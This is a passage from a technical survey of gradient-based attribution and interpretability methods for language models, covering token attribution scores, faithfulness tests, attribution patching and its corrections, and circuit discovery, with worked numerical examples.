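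Other recommendations concern the conclusions readers will draw. Günther and colleagues want explanations to include information about how complex the model is, such as a limit on how fast its gradient changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely before choosing a method. Listing the assumptions does not replace either step. Suppose a report gives an attribution of 1 at x = 2, from integrated gradients along a straight line from a baseline of 0. Readers have everything they need to reproduce the number, but they still have to compute f(2.1) to know whether to raise x.

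## Gradients over the words of a language model's prompt

A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a photograph's brightness can. Language models process text as tokens, and their first layer looks up each token's embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers learned in training. The rest of the network is differentiable with respect to those numbers, so researchers take the input gradient with respect to the embeddings. This gives thousands of derivatives per token, but readers usually want one score.

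### One score per token

Let x be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the chosen output with respect to it. The two common scores are the norm ‖g‖ and the dot product x · g, which is gradient × input added up over the coordinates. They can rank tokens differently, as in this example with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Token | x | g | ‖g‖ | x · g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0 |
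| B | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.12 | −1 |

The gradient's norm measures sensitivity, because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves. A has the largest norm. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is a rough measure of contribution, because it estimates, to first order, how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. By this measure, A contributes nothing because its embedding is perpendicular to the gradient, while B raises the output and C lowers it by the same amount.

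The norm cannot show this difference in sign. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used the norm to study how LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model, follows instructions. The logit for "truthful" was most sensitive to the word "deceive" in the prompt, but the norm doesn't show whether "deceive" raised or lowered that logit.

The name "gradient × input" also refers to a third score. In their comparisons, Liu and colleagues multiply x and g coordinate by coordinate and take the norm of the result, which gives 2.83 for A instead of 0. This score depends on the choice of axes. If engineers rotated the embedding space and adjusted the later weights to match, the model would compute the same function, but A's score could drop to 0. The norm of g and the dot product would stay the same.

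### Steps that reach no word

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies only 100,000 points in the embedding space, and a small step from one of them usually leads to a point that matches no token. The gradient therefore describes how the model would respond to inputs it never receives.

Replacing a word is a large step from its embedding x to another embedding x′, and the first-order estimate of the resulting change in the output is g · (x′ − x). For token A, this estimate is −3 for a replacement at (1, 2) and 0 for one at (4, 2). Neither estimate can be calculated from A's score alone, and both may be wrong because the steps are so large.

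Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the embedding space by averaging over real replacements. Their score for a prompt token is

ln [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token that could fill the position, weighted by the model's probability for each token given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual word and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative. If the two words are equally likely in context, the denominator is 0.35 and the score is 0.54. If the actual word is 95 per cent likely in context, the score is only 0.04. A predictable word therefore scores low even if replacing it would change the response completely. Computing the denominator exactly also requires a term for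 every token in the vocabulary, whereas a gradient takes one backward pass for the whole prompt.

### Which output to explain

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the choice of which output to explain matters even more than for an image classifier. The simplest option is the logit or log-probability of the token the model produced. The difference between two tokens' logits is often closer to what the user wants to know. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, where a prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. To find out why, they explained the logit of the comma minus the logit of " and".

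Sometimes there is no obvious token to explain. A translator could continue a sentence in many ways, and the gradient for one wording ignores the others. Liu and colleagues therefore try to explain the whole predictive distribution. Let y be the model's final hidden state, from which it computes its logits as Wy, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to one token's embedding. Their Jacobian Scopes all have the form

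score = ‖vᵀJ‖

and differ only in the direction v. If v is the row of W for a chosen token, the score is the norm of that token's logit gradient, which they call Semantic Scope.

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y changes the prediction most. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions. It is zero when nothing changes and never negative, so its gradient at the actual input is zero, and Liu and colleagues have to use its second-order term. For a small change δ in y, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where

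F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

and p is the vector of token probabilities. The direction v is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, this is the direction w₁ − w₂, the difference between their rows of W. Fisher Scope then ranks the prompt's tokens by the gradient norm of the logit difference, exactly as a contrast between the two would. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all logits equally and leaves F unchanged, so Fisher Scope also avoids this form of Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to single logits.

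Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself to measure which prompt tokens affect the model's confidence. Doubling the length of y doubles every logit, so logits of 2 and 0 become 4 and 0, and the first token's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. But a prompt token can also change confidence by changing the direction of y, which the score doesn't measure.

Liu and colleagues tested their own methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens to zero and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The tasks were LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a story passage, and translation from German to English. Three of the twelve settings show the range of results (higher is better):

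| Method | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Gradient × input (norm) | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.55 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

The best Scope was significantly ahead of the best existing method in 10 of the 12 settings. This comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three after seeing the scores. Most of the gains are also small compared with the gap between the ordinary gradient norm and random choice. More surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well without being given the token the test would measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's likely predictions depend most on the context that moves the whole distribution.

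The choice of filler affected the results considerably. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, integrated gradients no longer scored highest on Gemma-3 4B. For Gemma-3 1B on translation, the best score fell from 1.39 to 1.04 and the random score rose from 0.41 to 0.85.

### Attention and normalisation

Two parts of a transformer make its gradients hard to interpret. The first is attention, which passes information to each token from earlier ones. The model compares the token's query vector with a key vector from each earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors.

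The softmax in attention saturates, so its gradient can underestimate the effect of a large change in a token's score. If two tokens have scores of 5 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.993, and the derivative of this weight with respect to its score is 0.0066. The gradient predicts that lowering the score from 5 to 0 would reduce the weight by 0.03, but the weight actually falls by 0.49. Attention also multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input. For a product a·v, gradient × input assigns a·v to each factor, so the attributions sum to twice the output.

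The second part is normalisation. RMSNorm, the version in most current models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4), this is 3.54, and the first entry becomes 0.85. The gradient of that result is (0.18, −0.14), so gradient × input gives (0.54, −0.54), which adds up to zero. This happens for every input, because making the whole vector longer doesn't change the normalised result. Treating the divisor 3.54 as a constant gives attributions of (0.85, 0), which add up to the output, but it ignores that raising the second entry lowers the first one after normalisation.

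Versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers make simplifications of this kind. CP-LRP, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, treats both the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, so it leaves out why the model attended to a token. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes this by replacing softmax with its first-order approximation at the actual scores. The approximation has a constant term that belongs to no token and absorbs some relevance, so the attributions no longer add up exactly to the output. Software can compute AttnLRP as gradient × input with a modified backward pass.

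*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) combines the same softmax approximation with a fixed RMSNorm divisor. To avoid counting products twice, the method (LTP) gives half of the credit in attention to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. It passes the chosen token's row of W back through these simplified layers and takes the dot product of the result with each embedding.

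They compared LTP with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One test set the highest-scoring tokens to zero, which should lower the probability of the correct answer, and the other kept only those tokens, which should preserve it. The table gives the second result minus the first, so higher is better:

| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
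|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was close to random or worse, although the gradient norm had clearly beaten random choice in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models, tasks and deletion rules, so neither result shows how good the plain gradient is for text in general. Average attention weights, which require no gradient, nearly matched LTP on SQuAD.

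Jantsch and colleagues designed LTP, the winning method, and their comparison of input attributions does not include AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP. The comparison is therefore good evidence that simplifying the backward pass helps, but not that LTP is the best way to simplify it. They also report that the constant terms absorb about 2.3 per cent of the relevance in each layer. Over the model's 32 layers, this adds up to about three-quarters. In line with this, the sum of LTP's attributions differs from the chosen logit by an average of 73 per cent, compared with 101 per cent for gradient × input.

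### Adding curvature

Baehrens and colleagues suggested using the Hessian where the gradient is zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use this idea in a score with three parts:

score = M × (½S + ½I)

M measures how much attention flows from the token to the position of the prediction, weighted by the size of the value vectors. S is the size of the token's part of the Hessian of the predicted token's log-probability. I is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token. Computing I requires masking the token, so HETA is only partly a derivative-based method.

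The Hessian does not solve saturation in general. Pramanik and colleagues motivate its use with the function ln(1 + exp(t)), whose slope is almost zero when t is very negative. But at t = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.000045, so the Hessian also gives the input almost no weight. It does help at a peak, as in Baehrens and colleagues' example.

The results support the combination more than the Hessian itself. In an ablation with the model GPT-J 6B, the full method scored 9.78 on a faithfulness test called Soft-NC. The Hessian part alone scored 2.89, the attention part 3.12 and the masking part 2.23.

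Pramanik and colleagues also built paragraphs from an irrelevant passage followed by one containing the answer to a question. Their score is the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the irrelevant passage. HETA's attributions are never negative and the shares add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 1, but they report values from 4.25 to 5.10. These values must be on some other scale, which makes them hard to interpret.

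### Keeping the amount of text equal

Soft-NC removes each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, and measures how much the prediction changes. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability and measures how well the prediction is preserved. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that, because both tests use the scores as probabilities, a method can do better by giving every token a higher score.

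In a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on Soft-NS. Saliency, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients kept 18 to 21 words and reached between 0.087 and 0.089. The random scores did better because they kept about four times as much text.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average score equals a fixed value π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second set is the square of the first, so both methods rank the words identically, but without the correction the test would keep an average of 1.5 words for the first and 1.07 for the second. For π = 0.5, the correction leaves the first set unchanged and takes the square root of the second, making the two sets equal. Huang and Chan repeat the test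 for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five datasets. On the test that keeps text, gradient-based methods now beat random scores. On Llama, DeepLIFT averaged 0.505, gradient × input and integrated gradients 0.504, saliency 0.500 and random scores 0.427. No method was clearly best on both models. In the example they plot in detail, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. They cannot tell whether the methods rank the most important words wrongly or the models need a lot of context.

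In the text-removal test, the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention scores, had the highest average on both models. Its lead on Llama depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, while plain attention and a method that zeroes each token in turn averaged 0.57. On Mistral, saliency (0.490) did slightly worse than random scores (0.499).

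The correction removes one source of error but still sets embeddings to zero, which creates unnatural inputs. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected tests, so part of HETA's large lead may come from the size of its scores.

### Explaining real failures

Most of these tests use short prompts and known answers. Tan and colleagues instead asked whether attribution could explain mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. For each failure, four language models proposed the first wrong token and people checked the result. The researchers then looked for a contrast token that would have led toward the right answer, and required the wrong token's logit to be at least 1 higher than the contrast token's. They used AttnLRP to attribute this logit difference to the prompt and the text generated so far.

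| Benchmark | Model | Failures | Usable contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

The most common obstacle was that no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. Even among usable cases, the heatmap gave no clue in 23 of the 57 from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH that were analyzed in detail. If the same proportion held for all usable failures on IFEval and EvalPlus, the heatmap would help with only about one failure in eight.

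When Tan and colleagues found an explanation for a failure, it was usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. In the itinerary example, the word "commas" counted against writing a comma in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Judging whether the attributions explain a failure is partly subjective. Two annotators agreed in only 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. Afterwards they agreed on 88 per cent of the coding cases.

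Mathematical mistakes were the hardest to explain. In one, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A heatmap can show that the output depends on 1.0175 and 20, but not where the calculation went wrong. Finding the error would require attributing the output to the network's internal components.

Tan and colleagues also compared methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in 3.3 per cent of cases. Tan and colleagues did not invent either LRP method, so this comparison is more independent than most of the others. It tested only whether masking removed the preference for the wrong token, not whether the model then gave the right answer.

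They also found that the instructions had more negative relevance in larger models, and took this as evidence of genuine improvement. Part of this change is automatic, because the attributions approximately add up to the logit difference, which becomes negative when a larger model prefers the correct token. Only the distribution of the change across the prompt provides further evidence.

### Long generated reasoning

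Current models often write long reasoning before they answer, and each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. If a researcher differentiates the final answer while keeping the reasoning fixed, the result omits the prompt's effect on the reasoning itself. The full probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer | prompt) = the sum of P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

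Suppose a model can reason in two ways, one that always leads to the answer "yes" and one that always leads to "no". With the reasoning held fixed, the answer doesn't depend on the prompt, so the gradient of its probability with respect to the prompt is zero. But if a small change in the prompt raises the probability of the first line of reasoning at a rate of 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises at the same rate. Estimating this effect requires sampling many responses, because choosing a token is not differentiable.

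Explaining the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, recovers some of the missing influence. Shilpika and colleagues' score does this for a fixed response. However, the score explains why the model wrote that particular text, including its incidental wording, even though different reasoning might have led to the same answer.

Tan and colleagues turned reasoning off for three of their four benchmarks to make errors easier to locate. As a check, they repeated 21 IFEval cases with reasoning on, and the annotators' labels stayed the same in 16. In four others, the model approached the task differently and the tokens to compare changed. In the last, it never stopped generating text. This suggests that their categories of failure are fairly stable for short instructions and a very small model, but it doesn't test whether attributions can trace an influence through thousands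 of intermediate tokens. Tan and colleagues propose comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead of single tokens, since many errors build up gradually and can't be pinned to one wrong token.

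## Gradients with respect to a network's internal activations

Backpropagation also computes the output's derivative with respect to every internal activation. Researchers use these derivatives to find which components of the network contribute to a behaviour, whereas a heatmap over a prompt shows only which words the output depends on. The components are usually attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer), MLP blocks (layers that process each token separately), or single neurons inside those blocks.

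### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. Suppose a prompt tells a model that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary. The experiment needs a second prompt of the same form but with a different answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace the second "John" with a third name, which makes Mary and John about equally likely. The procedure has three steps:

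1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the first prompt again, but give one component the activation it had on the second prompt, and let the later layers recompute.
3. Measure the change in a chosen output, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the component's effect is −2. The second prompt is the baseline, so changing it can change the effect.

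Step 2 takes a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers usually average over many pairs of prompts, which multiplies the number of passes.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the second, and M the output as a function of that activation. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the first-order Taylor approximation of it is

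estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes give a and δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

Suppose the output is a², where the activation a is 1 and the change δ is 1. The change raises the output from 1 to 4, so the true effect is 3. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, and adding it to the estimate gives exactly 3.

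The estimate of 2 is wrong because it is meant to predict the result of an experiment, which anyone with access to the model can run. There is no such experiment for checking a saliency map that is read as a map of importance. Because these estimates can be checked, Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by their estimates and then patching only those at the top. This catches components whose estimates are too high, but misses those whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, because they rank too low to be patched.

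### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. The first is saturation, especially in the attention softmax. If patching a token's key vector lowers the token's attention score from 5 to 0, as in the earlier example, its attention weight falls far more than the gradient predicts.

The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the weights by the output's gradient with respect to them. This removes the large error in the example, though the method still uses a straight-line approximation for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

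The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a ten-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, one of the ten estimates is 1.00, eight are 0.01, and the one for the component's own layer is 0. The result is 0.12, so the component is no longer overlooked. This is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence, because the average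 doesn't estimate the total effect.

Some important components may still be ranked too low. To look for them, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the low-ranked components and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be.

### Averaging or replacing the gradient

Another remedy for saturation is to average the gradient between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. Hanna and colleagues apply this to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. For a², averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points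 gives 2.8, and averaging along the whole path gives exactly 3.

Averaging also lets researchers use the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction as the output. With this output, plain EAP would score every edge zero, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the unpatched prompt.

Blending the prompts changes all the activations together, whereas activation patching changes one at a time. Suppose the output is a·b and both activations rise from 1 to 2. Patching a alone raises the output by 1, which is what the plain gradient predicts. The gradient with respect to a averages 1.5 along the joint path, so averaging makes the estimate worse here. One could instead integrate along each component's own path, but this takes a separate set of backward passes for each component.

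*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still needs only a single backward pass, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. As in CP-LRP, its rules hold attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. They also treat GELU, x·Φ(x), as multiplication by a fixed number Φ(x) between 0 and 1.

For GELU, RelP replaces the slope at x with Φ(x), the average slope between x and zero. Its prediction is therefore exact when a patch moves x to zero, but can be far off for other patches. At x = −2, the slope is −0.085 and Φ(x) is 0.023. If a patch moves x to 0, the output rises by 0.046, as RelP predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. If the patch moves x to 2, the output rises by 2.0, but RelP predicts a rise of only 0.09.

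Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object, in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A few very large errors can bring a correlation close to zero, so the 0.006 does not mean that the gradient was wrong about every component. The gains from RelP were smaller for attention outputs, and the method requires engineers to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

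### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the whole error, whatever its cause. It has two parts:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation. It includes curvature from every later layer, so it can differ greatly from the curvature of the component itself. For example, if a component computes u = 3z and a later layer squares u, the component has no curvature of its own, but the output is 9z², whose second derivative with respect to z is 18.

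Zhang and Wang measured the network's curvature and the local curvature in three model families. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local value, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

Software can compute the network-level term without building the Hessian. It takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiates the result to get Hδ. This requires an extra backward pass, which raises the total time to about 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

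The correction is exact for a² but not in general. For a³, again with a = 1 and δ = 1, the true effect is 7, the first-order estimate is 3 and the corrected estimate is 6. Splitting the change into K equal steps and correcting each one divides the remaining error by K², so it falls from 1 to 0.25 with two steps and to 0.04 with five.

The same term gives a warning about individual estimates. The reliability score is

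R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

A low score means the estimate is probably accurate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For a², the score is 0.5, which exactly equals the error of 1 divided by the estimate of 2. For a³, the score is 1, but the error is 1.33 times the estimate because the score ignores the remainder.

A threshold of 0.3 on the score flagged 40 per cent of the 3,600 heads and neurons tested in Pythia-410M. The flagged components accounted for 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of flagged components had estimates that inaccurate. The score is therefore useful for choosing which estimates to recheck, but a flag alone is not enough reason to reject one.

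Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. Their main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" means completing factual statements:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
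|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Among the bigger models, the correction reduced error most for Llama-3.1-8B on names, by 82 per cent. On facts, it removed only 8 per cent of that model's error. For Pythia-410M on names, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation.

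The integrated gradients in the last column follow each head's own path, so with enough steps they should match activation patching exactly. For Llama-3.1-8B this would have taken 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. But on Pythia-410M, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error, which was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. This suggests that part of the measured error comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the intervention and the estimate, and that higher-order corrections would not remove that part.

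An attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also report that the correction removed 77 per cent of the error for Pythia-410M's attention heads, compared with 34 per cent for AtP*. This comparison is less certain because they wrote their own version of AtP* and describe its treatment of cancellation differently from the way Kramár and colleagues do.

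### Learning from a few exact measurements

The error can also be estimated without curvature. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, calculate how far off each estimate was, and add the median error to all the estimates they did not check. If three sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.2. They use the rest of their allotted patching runs on the components with the largest estimates.

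In Gemma-2-9B, 256 measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons gave 17 to 26 per cent less error than spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain was mostly in the accuracy of smaller ones. In a model with 32 billion weights, the reduction in error was 14 to 18 per cent. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead shifted the estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the result was worse than no shift in eight of nine settings.

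Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects over many factual prompts by 75 to 79 per cent, but they increased the error by 52 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on the names task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sample was biased, because they had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimate was large.

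### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to simplify the model until the gradient is exact. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces a particular output. The researchers replaced the MLP blocks with a substitute trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. For a single prompt, the researchers then fixed the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt, and added error terms so that the simplified model gives the same output as the original.

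With these quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus constants. The gradient along the direct connection between two features is the weight in that sum. Each edge in the graph is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by this gradient. If the activation is 2 and the gradient is 1.5, the edge is 3, which is exactly how much the earlier feature adds to the later feature's input.

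The graph's predictions are exact only in the simplified model. In the original model, changing a feature can also change where the attention heads attend and how normalisation scales the result. Like CP-LRP, the graph does not show why a head attended to a particular token. Researchers therefore check the predictions by changing features in the original model.

Gradients can also accurately estimate the effects of patching features without any freezing. Zhang and Wang split the activations at two layers of GPT-2 into features and patched about 2,500 features at each layer. The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the true effects was above 0.999. A single feature usually accounts for a small part of an activation, so patching it changes the activation only slightly.

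### Whether the same circuit recurs

Researchers use these scores to select a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should be similar across examples of the task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. For each example, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6 per cent of these components belonged to the task's common circuit, the set of components kept for at least half of the examples. For individual neurons, the figure was 3.9 per cent.

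Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent partly because they are not specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Therefore, either at least one method identifies the components poorly or incompletely, or the model has several circuits that could each perform the task.

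There is good evidence that several circuits can do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using words grouped by how common they were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the difference doesn't show that the model handles them separately. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect the difference in small networks trained to follow two different rules.

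In other cases, a change of circuit may reflect a real change in how the model works. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. The scores fell into about five groups, depending on which number was longer and by how much. Swapping the two numbers also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 per cent. The number of groups depends on the threshold for calling two circuits similar, and the link between the groups and accuracy is only a correlation. To show that two circuits compute different things, a researcher would have to test each one on the other's examples, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

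The second prompt is another source of variation. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by computing the weight gradient for several paraphrases of each prompt and looking for directions that the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, the method roughly matched or outperformed the EAP methods. However, a weight gradient does not measure the effect of replacing an activation.

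### From single effects to a circuit

Even perfect estimates of each activation's individual effect would not guarantee a correct circuit. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, both equal to 1, and patching sets an activation to 0. Patching either one alone has no effect, but patching both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A ranking by individual effects would therefore leave both out of the circuit. Language models contain similar redundancy, since some attention heads take over when researchers disable others.

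A circuit therefore has to be tested separately. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model's behaviour stays the same when every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the second prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although both overlapped heavily with circuits researchers had found by hand. Overlap with a known circuit is weak evidence of faithfulness because a few missing edges can break the computation.

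More accurate scores often produce more faithful circuits, but not always. Zhang and Wang built circuits for six combinations of model and task, and their five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on two measures of faithfulness in five of them. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the names task. On the first measure, where higher is better, EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the corrected estimates scored 2.15. On the second, where lower is better, plain EAP did best with 0.045, while the corrected estimates scored 0.054.

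The way researchers select edges can matter as much as the scores. If they keep only the highest-scoring edges, some may not connect to the output, because the next edge on the path scored too low to be kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect on the circuit that remains. In models with more than 160 million weights, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Hanna and colleagues had already replaced simple ranking with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits from the same scores.

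The test can also be too lenient. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the method selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
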